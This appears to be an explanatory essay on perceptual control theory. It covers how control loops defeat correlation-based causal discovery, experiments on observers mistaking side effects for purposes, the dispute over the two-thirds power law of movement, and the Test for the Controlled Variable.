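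He illustrated the theory with a boiler attendant who has to keep steam pressure at 300 pounds per square inch. The attendant cannot see who is drawing off steam elsewhere in the building, so he cannot plan in advance how to move the burner control. His own actions also help to produce the gauge reading, so it is not simply a stimulus to which he responds. According to Powers, neither psychologists' theories of planned commands nor their theories of responses to stimuli could explain how anyone does this job.

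Engineers had long known how to build machines that control by negative feedback. *PCT and Beyond* (2016) points out that negative feedback is everywhere in robotics, especially in low-level motor control. On this view, perceptual control theory adds the hierarchy of control systems and the claim that living things control what they perceive rather than what they do. Powers said that control engineers knew the property behind the behavioural illusion well, but behavioural scientists did not.

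The theory's supporters have often relied on the close fit of their models, and Powers reported that correlations above 0.99 between simulated and real behaviour were common. His own derivation shows why this is weaker evidence than it seems. Any model that keeps the bar steady has to move the handle as a mirror image of the disturbance, so a rival model with a different mechanism would fit almost as well. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* describes a more demanding test, in which researchers fitted a model to each of twenty adults following a moving target. Each person's own model simulated that person's later tracking better than models fitted to other people, and the settings were still consistent a week later. So even good tracking carries some information about the individual, though comparing settings of one model cannot show that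 its structure is right.

The upper levels of the hierarchy have attracted more doubt. A Slate Star Codex review of Powers's 1973 book found the theory convincing for muscle tension and posture but not for abstractions such as honesty or communism. The reviewer imagined a man who eats chocolate every day. If his local shop closes and he walks to another, he was controlling his chocolate intake. If he eats cupcakes instead, a supporter of the theory can say he was controlling his food intake all along. The reviewer concluded that no result could refute the theory at this level.

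Powers had argued that any specific model of the hierarchy can be refuted, because each level must control something observable and resist disturbances to it. That is a fair answer when a researcher names the variable before the experiment. The reviewer's complaint still applies to the theory as a whole, because a failed test rules out only one guess about what the person controls. Powers also admitted that a working model with many levels was "still only a distant prospect".

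Supporters of perceptual control theory have continued to make their case to other psychologists, for example in *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015). Their best-known dispute with mainstream psychology is about confidence. Powers predicted in 1991 that greater belief in their own ability could make people perform worse, because those who think they are closer to their goal see less error to correct and may put in less effort. *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance* (Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) noted that hundreds of studies had found the opposite, but that several studies following the same people over time had found a negative effect.

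Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke replied in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003) that nine meta-analyses contradicted this finding. Vancouver answered in *Response to Bandura* that comparing people cannot show whether confidence improves performance or good performance builds confidence. In his experiments with the code-breaking game Mastermind, players who were more confident on average also did better on average, with a correlation of 0.54, so a positive correlation between people can coexist with a negative one within each person.

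Bandura and Locke also objected that people not only reduce the gap between where they are and where they want to be, but also create new gaps by setting themselves harder goals. In Powers's hierarchy, a higher loop could raise a lower loop's reference value, so a student who aims for a better grade might be correcting an error in something more general, such as progress towards a career. To test this explanation rather than just use it to save the theory, a researcher would have to specify what the higher loop controls, disturb it, and see whether the student's target grade changes as predicted.

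## Can correlations reveal the causal links inside a control loop?

Powers could set the disturbances in his experiments himself, but economists and ecologists often have to work out what causes what from records alone. *Causal discovery* methods do this statistically, by inferring a diagram of causes from the pattern of correlations in the records. Most of these methods depend on an assumption that does not hold in a good control system.

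### Why causal discovery needs Faithfulness

The diagram is a *causal graph*, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Two assumptions connect the graph to the data. Under the *Markov condition*, a variable whose direct causes are fixed is statistically independent of everything except its own effects. Kennaway sums this up as "no correlation without causation". *Faithfulness* is the converse, "no causation without correlation". It holds if variables are independent only where the graph and the Markov condition require it.

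The Markov condition alone rules out very little. As Zhang and Spirtes explain in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (2008), a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any pattern of independence. A researcher who finds that two variables are independent must therefore also assume faithfulness to remove the arrow between them and conclude that neither affects the other.

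A standard procedure called the PC algorithm does this systematically. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the pair is independent, either outright or with some other variables held fixed. It then tries to determine the direction of the remaining links. Rain and a lawn sprinkler on a timer, for example, are independent. But if we know the lawn is wet, learning that it hasn't rained makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. When two variables are independent until a third is fixed, the algorithm therefore draws arrows from both to the third.

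In the usual counterexample to Faithfulness, two causal paths cancel. Birth control pills can promote thrombosis through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis. If the two effects balanced exactly, women who took the pill would get thrombosis as often as women who did not. The algorithm would then remove the link between the pill and thrombosis, even though the pill affects thrombosis in two ways.

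### A simulated controller

Kennaway's first example is the controller mentioned earlier, whose output keeps changing for as long as any error remains:

rate of change of *o* = *k*(*r* − *p*)

*p* = *o* + *d*

He set *k* to 100, so the controller settles in about 0.01 seconds. He held the reference value at 0 and let the disturbance vary smoothly and randomly over periods of about a second. After 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were:

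| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | no | −0.999 |

The disturbance can affect the output only through the controlled variable, which does not correlate noticeably with either. Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero here, because two unrelated signals of this kind can easily correlate that strongly by chance.

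The −0.999 correlation has the same explanation as the handle movements that mirrored the disturbance in Powers's experiments. The 0.002 correlation follows from the first equation. When *r* is 0, the controlled variable is proportional to the output's rate of change, and in the long run a quantity that varies within fixed bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change.

The proof is short. Let *x* be the quantity, measured from its own average, and let *ẋ* be its rate of change. Their correlation is the average of *x* times *ẋ*, divided by both standard deviations. But *x* times *ẋ* is the rate of change of *x*²/2, so its average between times *a* and *b* is:

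(*x*(*b*)² − *x*(*a*)²) / 2(*b* − *a*)

If *x* ends where it started, this average is exactly zero. Otherwise, the numerator stays bounded while the denominator grows with time, so the average shrinks towards zero. A bounded quantity rises through any level about as often as it falls through it, so knowing the level does not help predict whether the quantity is rising or falling.

The remaining figure, 0.043, is the correlation between *p* and *d*. Since *d* = *p* − *o*, and *p* and *o* are uncorrelated, this correlation must equal the standard deviation of *p* divided by that of *d*. In Kennaway's run, the standard deviation of the disturbance *d* was 23.2 times that of the controlled variable *p*, and 1/23.2 is 0.043. A better controller would make the correlation smaller still.

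The simpler thermostat equation, *o* = *k*(*r* − *p*), gives a different result in theory. Its output depends only on the current error, so with a fixed dial the output and the room temperature correlate perfectly, at −1. But an observer has to measure the room temperature, which varies by only 0.16 degrees when *k* = 30 and the weather varies by 5 degrees. A thermometer with random errors of half a degree would weaken the measured correlation to about −0.3.

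Faithfulness is also about independence, and two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. The two are uncorrelated, although the voltage fully determines the current. If the voltage follows a sine wave, a plot of one against the other is an ellipse, which makes the relationship obvious. But if the voltage varies randomly and the measurements are too far apart in time, the plot is a shapeless cloud, and every measure of dependence tends to zero. The link can be detected only if the measurements are close enough together to follow the curve.

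### Unmeasured and fast disturbances

A researcher who could measure everything in Kennaway's loop would find that *p* always equals *o* + *d*. In practice, nobody can list every influence on a room's temperature, so Kennaway's Example 3 splits the disturbance into a measured part, with 90% of the variance, and an unmeasured part with the other 10%. The useful correlation, between the controlled variable and the sum of the output and the measured disturbance, then falls from 1 to 0.132. It falls this far because the unmeasured part, though small compared with the whole disturbance, varies about seven times as much as the controlled variable. The misleading correlation, between the output and the measured disturbance, is still −0.947.

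Cosma Shalizi's exercise *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) gives a more hopeful result. A householder measures the outdoor temperature every morning and sets the heating, a little carelessly, to cancel its effect. The indoor temperature is then uncorrelated with the outdoor temperature. But regressing the indoor temperature on both the outdoor temperature and the heating correctly shows that they have equal and opposite effects. The householder's carelessness makes this possible because it varies the heating independently of the weather, as an experiment would.

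The regression also includes the only thing the heating systematically responds to. A feedback controller responds to anything that moves its controlled variable, including influences that nobody recorded. The correlations and standard deviations Kennaway reports for Example 3 imply that a similar regression there would estimate that each unit of output changes the controlled variable by about 0.02 units, when the true figure is 1.

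Fast disturbances change the pattern. In Example 5, Kennaway reduced the gain to 1, so that the controller took about a second to settle, and made the disturbance vary over a tenth of a second. The controller could not keep up, so the controlled variable mostly followed the disturbance, which made the causal link between them visible. The output and the controlled variable remained uncorrelated, since the proof holds at any speed. In the fast version of Example 3, Kennaway reports that the output correlates with nothing. At intermediate speeds, a researcher would see a mixture of the slow and fast patterns.

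### A candle near the thermostat

Kennaway also describes how someone might misread a control loop even after intervening. A person puts a lit candle near a room thermostat. The candle warms the thermostat, which turns down the furnace, so the rest of the room gets colder. An observer who has found the furnace but doesn't know about the thermostat may notice that the furnace produces less heat whenever the candle is there. He might then try to find out how the furnace senses candles.

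The observer is right that the candle affects the furnace, but wrong to infer that the system has a sensor for candles. The thermostat registers only the temperature around it, and would react in the same way to a crowd of people or warm weather. The candle affects the furnace through this temperature, which is easy to overlook because the system keeps it almost constant. The observer could discover his mistake by moving the candle to a corner far from the thermostat, where the furnace would respond much less to it.

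### The Federal Reserve's thermostat

Economists call a version of this problem Milton Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), Friedman compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate. He compared later inflation to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat, set to a gradually falling temperature.

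Friedman explained the change with the equation *MV* = *Py*. The quantity of money, *M*, times its velocity, *V* (the speed at which it circulates), equals the price level, *P*, times the output of goods and services, *y*. To keep prices stable, the Federal Reserve has to adjust *M* to offset changes in *V* and *y*. Velocity rose far above its trend in the 1990s, peaked in 1997 and then fell back. According to Friedman, the Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and increased it to 7.5% during the fall. Inflation stayed low throughout both periods.

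Friedman wrote this to praise the Federal Reserve and did not discuss correlations, but his account implies a statistical problem. Money growth more than doubled while inflation hardly moved, so someone who compared only these two might conclude that money has no effect on prices. If Friedman was right, though, money growth varied because the Federal Reserve was using it to keep prices steady.

But these figures cannot show that Friedman was right, because economists calculate velocity from the other three quantities in the equation, which he called a truism. If prices and production grow steadily, calculated velocity has to fall whenever money growth speeds up, even if money has no effect on prices. The decades of poor control before 1985 are better evidence for Friedman's view, because the Federal Reserve was then, as he put it, a major source of instability.

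### Is the failure a rare coincidence?

The main defence of Faithfulness is that it fails only through an exact numerical coincidence. In the thrombosis example, the two paths cancel only if their strengths are equal and opposite. If the strengths could take any value in a continuous range, with no special weight on particular values, the probability of an exact match would be zero.

This argument depends on how likely the different values are. *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) repeats an example in which a city improves its roads, expects more speeding as a result, and deliberately cancels the effect on deaths by hiring just enough police to prevent any increase.

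A control loop does not need planners to find the right values. The proof that the output and the controlled variable are uncorrelated does not depend on the value of *k*, so it holds for a gain of 50 or 200. At either gain, the output also mirrors the disturbance, because the loop keeps adjusting the output until the error is gone. Kennaway therefore calls these violations robust. Weinberger agrees that the defence fails for homeostasis, the process by which an organism or device keeps a quantity within a range, and he expects such violations to be widespread.

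Tests of causal discovery may miss this kind of failure. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for time-series methods, creates violations of Faithfulness by making one causal path partly cancel another. A method could handle such cases well and still fail on a control loop.

### Can the data show that something is wrong?

A better reply, from Zhang and Spirtes, is that some violations are detectable. In their example, a right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and whether he presses the detonator affects whether there is an explosion, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion.

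The bite and the explosion are independent whether or not the hand is fixed. In an ordinary causal chain from the bite through the hand to the explosion, the two would be dependent until the hand was fixed. If both affected the hand, they would become dependent once it was fixed, as with rain and the sprinkler. Neither graph fits, so a researcher can tell that Faithfulness has failed without knowing the true graph. A more cautious version of the PC algorithm returns "don't know" in such cases. In simulations by Ramsey and colleagues, it was also more accurate than the original on moderate amounts of data, even when Faithfulness held.

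Zhang and Spirtes put thermostats in the same group. Turning on a furnace affects the temperature at first, but the effect disappears once the thermostat has corrected for it. They prove that a violation can go undetected only if three variables are all directly linked to each other and some of their effects cancel.

Their proof covers only graphs without loops. Kennaway checked the relevant condition on a version of his controller with a varying reference value, and found that six of the twelve correlations it requires to be non-zero were zero. He concluded that the data from each of his examples fit some causal graph faithfully, but not the real one.

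Suppose a researcher studying the first example has unlimited, exact measurements of the weather, the boiler and the room temperature, taken at well-spaced moments. The boiler and the room temperature are independent, but once the weather is fixed, each determines the other, because *p* − *o* = *d*. The rain and the sprinkler follow the same pattern, so the PC algorithm would wrongly draw arrows from the boiler and the room temperature to the weather. We would reject that graph only because we already know that boilers do not control the weather. A biologist studying an unfamiliar set of hormones might not know enough to spot a similar mistake.

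### Models at different time scales

Weinberger argues that homeostasis violates Faithfulness without making causal inference unsound. His example is the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two rotating balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. A brief increase in the engine's workload affects its speed for a few moments, but once the governor has compensated, the speed is independent of that increase.

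On this view, a short-term model with an arrow from workload to speed is correct for short-term data, and a long-term model with no arrow from a brief increase in workload to the later speed is also correct. Faithfulness fails only when someone extends the short-term model to times after the engine has recovered.

This is convincing for temporary disturbances. Opening a window for a minute at noon has no effect on the temperature at midnight. It is less convincing for the boiler's output, because the boiler warms the room on every time scale. A long-term model without an arrow from boiler to room would badly mispredict what happens when the boiler breaks down. Weinberger's long-term model of the governor keeps a path from the steam supply to the engine speed, but he derived it from the machine's known equations. Someone with only a table of correlations doesn't have those equations and may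 not know how fast the system settles.

Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, adds that the governor does not hold the speed strictly constant, since a lasting increase in workload changes it slightly. He thinks the governor's function is better described as matching the steam supply to demand. Body temperature and blood pressure also vary with an organism's needs. Where control is imperfect in this way, a researcher with precise enough measurements can still find some dependence.

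### Effects that change sign

*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) argues that causal links can also become invisible in systems that do not control anything. In nonlinear systems, the effect of one variable on another often depends on the state of the whole system. In the article's simplified predator-prey example, more predators go with slower prey growth in one phase and faster prey growth in the other. If the system spends equal time in each phase, the two effects average out, and predator numbers and prey growth look almost independent in the combined data.

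The article calls this "effective independence", because the remaining dependence is too weak to detect in a realistic sample. It claims that this requires no fine-tuning, but in the example the effects in the two phases must roughly cancel. If they were equally strong but the system spent 70% of its time in one phase, 40% of the effect would remain in the average. The article also proves a theorem, but only for variables separated by long time lags, where fading dependence is less surprising. A researcher who can identify the phases can avoid the problem by analysing them separately.

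When the phases are hidden, the article recommends methods such as convergent cross mapping, which reconstruct a system's dynamics from the detailed shape of its time series. It acknowledges that these methods can fail when the data are noisy or when two variables follow the same seasonal cycle.

### What a researcher can still conclude

Correlations between perception and action can provide evidence about how a control loop works when measurements are fast enough, control is imperfect or the output varies independently. Engineers use some of this evidence to estimate the parts of a working loop. Kennaway therefore goes too far in writing that, in a system with unrecognised control loops, these correlations "must fail to yield any knowledge about how it works".

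The replies do not refute his narrower conclusion. When a system controls a variable well against slow disturbances, and a researcher has recorded only some of those disturbances, a missing correlation is not evidence that a causal link is missing, nor is a strong correlation evidence of a direct link. More data of the same kind would not help. The pattern can still be a clue, because researchers using the Test for the Controlled Variable look for an expected effect that fails to appear.

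Interventions can recover the causal links. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that many natural systems have stabilising pathways that cancel out. It argues that experimenters can still identify the causal structure if they set variables directly, which cuts them off from their usual causes. This requires a milder assumption than Faithfulness. With the thermostat, an experimenter would run the boiler by hand to see how the room responds, as well as putting the sensor in a box as before. Each intervention breaks the loop at a different point, so neither shows the system as it normally works. Kennaway warns that anyone who overpowers a control system in this way may see behaviour that it would never produce in ordinary use.

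## Do observers and scientists really mistake side effects for purposes and mechanisms?

Powers's derivation shows how an observer can misunderstand a control system, but not how often real people do. Willett, Marken and colleagues (*Control blindness*, 2017) later turned his rubber-band demonstration into a test of ordinary viewers.

### A knot, a dot and two pens

The researchers showed people a 32-second video of two pens moving on a whiteboard. Two rubber bands, knotted together, connect the pens, and a small dot marks the middle of the board. A demonstrator on the right moves one pen about, while a volunteer on the left has a private instruction to keep the knot over the dot. Each time the demonstrator pulls the knot one way, the volunteer pulls it back by moving the other pen about as far in the opposite direction. Both pens leave lines, so by the end the volunteer has drawn a large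 figure that looks a little like two kangaroos boxing.

The position of the knot is the controlled variable, and the dot marks its reference value. The demonstrator's pen supplies the disturbance, the volunteer's pen is the output, and the kangaroos are a side effect.

In the first study, visitors to university open days watched the video and wrote down what they thought the volunteer had been instructed to do. Nobody got it right, and 96 people (94%) mistook something unintended for the volunteer's aim. The paper gives the sample size as 102 in one place and 104 in another, but the percentage fits 102.

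In the second study, which was online, 26 of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before gave the correct answer. In the third, the researchers told 40 people to watch the knot as closely as possible and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five of the knot-watchers and four of the pen-watchers answered correctly.

Many of the wrong answers described a picture, such as the kangaroos, a horse or a map of Crete. Other viewers thought the volunteer was copying the demonstrator, doing the opposite, or trying to stop the demonstrator from drawing something. One suggested the volunteer was keeping the rubber band under strain, which is the right kind of goal but involves the wrong variable.

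Willett and colleagues also built a computer model of the volunteer from two control loops, one for the knot's horizontal distance from the dot and one for its vertical distance. When they fed in the demonstrator's pen positions from the video, the model drew the kangaroos too. Its pen positions correlated with the volunteer's at 0.98, with a typical error of about 3% of the range. The model contained no plan for a drawing, and it could not have been copying the demonstrator's pen because it sensed only the knot.

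The model is proof that a system can produce this picture without aiming to. It is weaker evidence about the volunteer, because a model that simply reversed the demonstrator's movements would fit about as well. Willett and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say the model shows the volunteer's only goal. We know the volunteer's goal mainly because the researchers gave the instruction.

### Was the task unfair to the viewers?

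The pens left lasting lines, but the knot left none. The introduction to the first study's video mentioned the pens and the rubber band, but not the knot or the dot. Viewers also could not pull on the band to see what the volunteer would do.

The marking was also strict. "Do the opposite of the person on the right" counted as wrong, although it describes the volunteer's movements accurately. A volunteer following that instruction would keep the knot near the dot without trying to, and the video would look almost the same, so viewers had little evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

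The kangaroo answers are harder to excuse, because whenever the left pen turned, the right pen turned the other way, which would be a strange coincidence if the volunteer were drawing freely. One viewer explained this by supposing that the volunteer was drawing an animal and the demonstrator was mimicking it.

The later studies removed some of the unfairness, with little effect. The online introduction mentioned the knot, but only 13% of new viewers were right. The third study tried to direct people's attention to the knot and only partly succeeded. On a scale from 0 to 10, the people directed to the knot rated their time looking at it at 4.8 on average, and their time looking at the pen at 4.3. The whole study had only nine correct answers, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from watching the knot.

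The researchers then suggested the correct answer and replayed the video. In the online study, 68% of new viewers found this answer highly believable. (For the first study, the paper reports 75% but also gives a count of 87 people, which would be about 85%.) Most viewers could apparently recognise the answer but had not thought of it themselves. But people may also just tend to accept an explanation that an experimenter offers.

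In an earlier experiment, reported in *The behavioral illusion* (Jordon, 1988), 160 people watched an operator use a mouse to hold an *x* in place on a screen while a computer disturbed it. An *o* on the same screen showed the movements of the mouse. When asked which of the two letters best represented the operator's behaviour, 87.5% of those who had watched uninterrupted control chose the *o*, as did 80% of those who had seen the operator let go of the mouse for a minute.

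This question is ambiguous, since the *o* did show what the operator's hand was doing. In a second experiment, 80 viewers answered the same question, but they could use a joystick to push one of the letters. The figures fell to 70% and 52.5%. People were less likely to overlook the controlled variable when they could interfere with it.

These experiments show that people can easily mistake a side effect for a purpose when they see only movements on a screen, but not how often this happens in ordinary life, where context helps. Someone who sees a bather adjust the hot tap can guess that the bather wants the water at a comfortable temperature.

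### Three kinds of illusion in research

Willett and colleagues suggest that psychologists make the viewers' mistake by studying behaviour that is only a side effect of what their participants are trying to do. Marken, Kennaway and Gulrez (2022), in *Behavioral illusions*, describe three kinds of illusion that arise when researchers study a system with strong negative feedback using methods suited to a system with none. Their subtitle, *The Snark is a Boojum*, draws an analogy with Lewis Carroll's poem about a hunt for a creature called the Snark. The Snark stands for the real function inside the organism, and the Boojum for a regularity that looks just like it.

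The *S-R (stimulus-response) illusion* is the mistake of thinking that a stimulus directly causes a response. One example is Powers's bird, whose head seemed to follow a precise rule about the image of a bug. Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*, add the knee-jerk, which seems to be a direct effect of the doctor's tap on the tendon. The tap does make a difference, as with Kennaway's candle and furnace, but the mistake is to leave out the controlled variable that the tap disturbs.

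The *reinforcement illusion* is the belief that a reward selects the behaviour that produced it. Powers's rat may instead be pressing the lever to keep up its supply of food.

The third kind is the *cognitive illusion*, in which researchers mistake a pattern in behaviour for the result of a plan or calculation in the brain.

A researcher has to find out what the organism controls before applying any of these names, so they do not help to detect an illusion. This is a particular problem in the best-known disputed case, a law about the speed of curved movements.

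### Why a hand slows down in a bend

In the 1890s, Binet and Courtier studied handwriting with an Edison pen, which burned marks into the paper at a fixed rate. The marks were closer together where the line curved more, so the hand must have been moving more slowly there. Catavitello, Ivanenko and colleagues (2016), in *Drawing ellipses in water*, recount how Lacquaniti, Terzuolo and Viviani turned this observation into a formula in 1983:

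*V* ≈ *cR*^(1/3)

*V* is the speed of the pen, *c* is a constant, and *R* is the radius of curvature, which is the radius of the circle that best fits the line at the pen's position. *R* is small in a tight bend. On an ellipse 20 centimetres long and 10 wide, *R* is 2.5 centimetres at the pointed ends and 20 centimetres, eight times as large, in the middle of the flatter sides. The law therefore predicts that the pen will move twice as fast there as at the ends.

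The same law is often called the two-thirds power law, because the exponent becomes 2/3 when researchers use angular speed and curvature instead of *V* and *R*. *Biological kinematics*, a review by Fraser, Di Luca and Cook (2025), lists studies that found such a law in walking, eye movements, monkeys' drawings and crawling fly larvae. Many researchers have taken the law as evidence about how the nervous system plans movements, for example by making them as smooth as possible.

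### An identity with a missing variable

Marken and Shaffer argued in 2017 that the law reveals nothing of the kind. They started with the formulas that researchers use to calculate speed and curvature from the pen's horizontal and vertical positions, *x* and *y*. One dot marks a velocity and two dots an acceleration:

*V* = (*ẋ*² + *ẏ*²)^(1/2)

*R* = *V*³/*D*, where *D* = |*ẋÿ* − *ẍẏ*|

Rearranging the second line gives:

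*V* = *D*^(1/3) *R*^(1/3)

This is an identity, which holds at every point where a smooth path bends, whatever is moving along it. In logarithms it becomes:

log *V* = ⅓ log *R* + ⅓ log *D*

Researchers usually estimate the exponent by regressing log *V* on log *R* alone. Marken and Shaffer objected that this leaves out *D*. Standard statistics then gives the slope *b* that such a regression will find:

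*b* = ⅓ + ⅓*s*

Here *s* is the slope from regressing log *D* on log *R*. If the two are uncorrelated, *s* is zero and the regression gives exactly 1/3. Marken and Shaffer called 1/3 the "true" exponent and treated any other result as a bias due to the missing variable. They concluded that the law researchers had discovered was a necessary consequence of how those researchers analysed their data.

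### Three ways round the same ellipse

Zago and colleagues replied that the equation is an identity that every movement must satisfy, so researchers cannot infer anything about physiology from it. They also pointed out that *D* itself depends on speed and curvature. Taylor (2018) noted in *Comments on Marken and Shaffer* that the exponents researchers find are often near 0.33 but sometimes far from it. In a passage that Marken and Shaffer quote, he also argued that correcting for *D* removes the observed effect of *R* and leaves only the tautology log *V* = log *V*.

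These objections are correct on the main point. *D* equals *V*³/*R*, so including it in the regression amounts to using speed to predict speed, and the fit will be perfect for any movement. The table below shows three ways a point could travel round the ellipse described above.

| Movement | Speed | *D* | Does the law hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | the same everywhere | 8 times as large at the pointed ends as on the flatter sides | no, the exponent is 0 |
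| A weight on an ideal spring, swinging round its resting point | twice as fast on the flatter sides as at the pointed ends | constant | yes, exactly |
| A planet, with the sun near one end | about 14 times as fast at one pointed end as at the other | varies | no, since *R* is the same at both ends |

The identity holds in all three cases but the law holds in only one, so the identity cannot explain why people's hands move more like the weight on the spring. The law holds if *D* is constant (*The two-thirds power law derived from an higher-derivative action*, 2024). The question is what keeps *D* roughly constant, or at least uncorrelated with *R*, when people draw.

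Taylor also claimed that Marken and Shaffer had misread the formulas, because the velocities used to calculate *R* could be those of any movement along the path. They replied that researchers calculate both *V* and *R* from the same recorded velocities. Marken and Shaffer's algebra is correct, but Taylor had a point, since the radius of curvature depends only on the shape of the line. Someone could measure it on a finished drawing without knowing how fast the pen had moved.

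### Marken and Shaffer's answer

In their reply, Marken and Shaffer defended the statistics by arguing that regression does not require its predictors to be independent of each other. That is true, but a perfect fit to an identity is still not an explanation. They accepted that planetary orbits do not follow the law, but added that thrown Frisbees, footballs and toy helicopters often do. From this they concluded that the exponent depends on the trajectory itself, however it was produced.

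If "trajectory" includes the timing of the movement, this conclusion is true by definition, and the law is a fact about timing that still needs explaining. If it means only the shape of the path, an experiment by Catavitello and colleagues contradicts it. Ten people drew near-ellipses inside a tank at a pace set by a metronome, with the tank empty and with it full of water, in either order. In some trials they followed the edge of a plastic template, so the path was the same in air and in water. On the horizontal surface, the average exponent with the template was 0.34 in air and 0.29 in water, so the drag of the water changed how speed varied along the same path.

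Marken and Shaffer also reported a new experiment. A person used a mouse to move a cursor in ellipses while a computer disturbed the cursor's position. In a typical trial, the cursor roughly followed the law (exponent 0.3), but the mouse did not (exponent 0.05) because its movements also had to cancel the disturbance. A simple control model reproduced the mouse's movements with an average correlation of 0.995.

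They took this as proof that the law does not reveal the mechanism. The experiment does show that the law need not hold for the hand's own movements, which is a problem for reading the law as a direct record of commands to the muscles. But the experiment also counts against their first argument. The identity applies to the mouse as much as to the cursor, and only the cursor followed the law. The person somehow preserved the cursor's pattern of speed against the disturbance, which suggests that the pattern is related to what the person was controlling.

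Marken and Shaffer came close to this view at the end of their reply. They discussed a 1992 experiment in which Viviani and Stucchi asked people to adjust a moving spot of light until its speed looked uniform. People chose exponents close to 0.33, so the speed looked uniform to them when the spot was slowing down in the bends. Marken and Shaffer suggested that people may control a perception of *affine velocity*, measured by *D*, and keep it constant. If so, the law would be evidence about a controlled variable and its reference value, but not about the rest of the mechanism.

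This is also quite different from Powers's behavioural illusion, in which the environment fixes the relation that misleads the observer. Speed and curvature are two features of one movement, and no feedback function forces a relation between them. Marken and Shaffer use the term more broadly, for any regularity that seems to reveal a mechanism but does not.

### What could keep *D* steady?

Several mechanisms can produce the law, which makes it poor evidence for any one of them. One proposal is that people move in a way that minimises *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Fraser and colleagues describe how Huh and Sejnowski used this idea in 2015 to predict different exponents for different shapes. An ellipse should give 0.33, a rounded square a lower exponent and a spiral a higher one. Measurements of people's drawings agreed, and Zago and colleagues later reproduced the result.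 Because the identity allows all of these exponents without predicting any of them, the result is good evidence that smoothness describes how people draw, though it does not show that the brain calculates jerk.

The body's mechanics can also produce the law. Catavitello and colleagues cite a simulation by Gribble and Ostry in which a jointed arm with springy muscles followed the law, although its control signal specified a constant speed. In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, a real robot arm used control loops to follow a target moving round an ellipse at constant speed. When the target was slow, the arm kept a constant speed too. But at the target's highest speed, about 0.8 circuits a second, the arm slowed down in the bends with an exponent of about 1/3.

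To go round an ellipse at constant speed, an arm has to combine its main back-and-forth swings with smaller, faster ones. An arm too sluggish to make the faster swings moves almost like the weight on the spring. In the robot, the law was therefore a side effect of control, much as Marken and Shaffer would expect. But it appeared only when the loops could not keep up with the target, so it did give some information about how they worked.

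Tongue movements partly fit this picture. Kuberski and Gafos (2019), in *The speed-curvature power law in tongue movements of repetitive speech*, recorded nine people repeating syllables at rates from 30 to 570 a minute and found that the law's parameters depended on the rate. According to Fraser and colleagues, the exponent was close to one-third only at the faster rates.

### Artefacts in the measurements

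Noise provides a better argument than the identity that the law is a statistical artefact. In *Noise and the two-thirds power law*, Maoz, Portugaly and colleagues simulated a pen going round an ellipse at constant speed, which should give an exponent of zero. Fraser and colleagues report that the law seemed to appear when the simulation included random position errors of about 2 millimetres and the analysis followed the usual steps. Purely random points also seemed to obey it.

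The reason is algebraic. If velocity and acceleration are independent and normally distributed, the expected slope of log *V* on log *R* is 2/7, or about 0.29, which is close to one-third. In the random trajectories of Maoz and colleagues, the exponent was on average only 0.05 away from one-third. Calculating velocities and accelerations from recorded positions amplifies small errors, so noise can move the measured exponent towards one-third even if the hand did not follow the law.

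Fraser and colleagues warn that common methods of filtering and regression can add to this bias, and that the bias may even explain why the law seems so widespread. They propose a standard analysis that should find the law only where it exists. They also list published exponents far from one-third, such as about a quarter for fly larvae and two-thirds for elephants' trunks.

Recent work has not settled where the law comes from. *Does the motor cortex draw on a wire plane?* (2026) still treats it as a robust finding and looks for a geometric explanation. In *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory-guided trajectories* (2025), people drew complex figures from memory without seeing their hands. Their speed rose more steeply with *R* than the law predicts and then levelled off on the straighter parts, roughly as minimum-jerk theory predicts. Fraser and colleagues find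 no consensus among neural, mechanical and statistical explanations.

The identity cannot be the explanation, and we cannot infer a plan in the brain directly from the law. This matters in practice because researchers have reported unusual exponents in drawings by autistic people and by people with Parkinson's disease who had not yet taken their medication, and some hope to use these exponents to detect such conditions. The identity is the same for everyone, so it cannot produce a difference between groups, but noise could if one group's movements were shakier.

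## How can one find out which variable a system controls?

Fewer of Jordon's viewers overlooked the controlled variable when they could push one of the letters with a joystick. The Test for the Controlled Variable applies such disturbances systematically. Marken's *Doing Research on Purpose* (2014) explains the idea with a fugitive who keeps seeing the same car in her mirror and wants to know whether its driver is tailing her or just going the same way. She can find out by making random turns, because a driver who only happened to share her route will soon disappear.

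Marken takes the basic steps from the psychologist Philip Runkel. With the checks that he and Powers recommend, the procedure is:

1. Propose a variable that the system might control, preferably one that can be measured. For the fugitive, this is the distance between the cars.
2. Predict how a disturbance would change the variable if nothing opposed it. If she turns off and the other driver carries on, the distance will grow quickly.
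3. Apply the disturbance.
4. Compare the actual change with the prediction. If they are about the same, the system probably does not control this variable, so go back to step 1.
5. If the change is much smaller, look for the output that cancelled it. Here, the other driver turned too.
6. Block the system's perception of the variable and check that the control ends. In thick fog, the other driver should lose her.
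7. Try other disturbances, and revise the proposal if any of them has its full effect.

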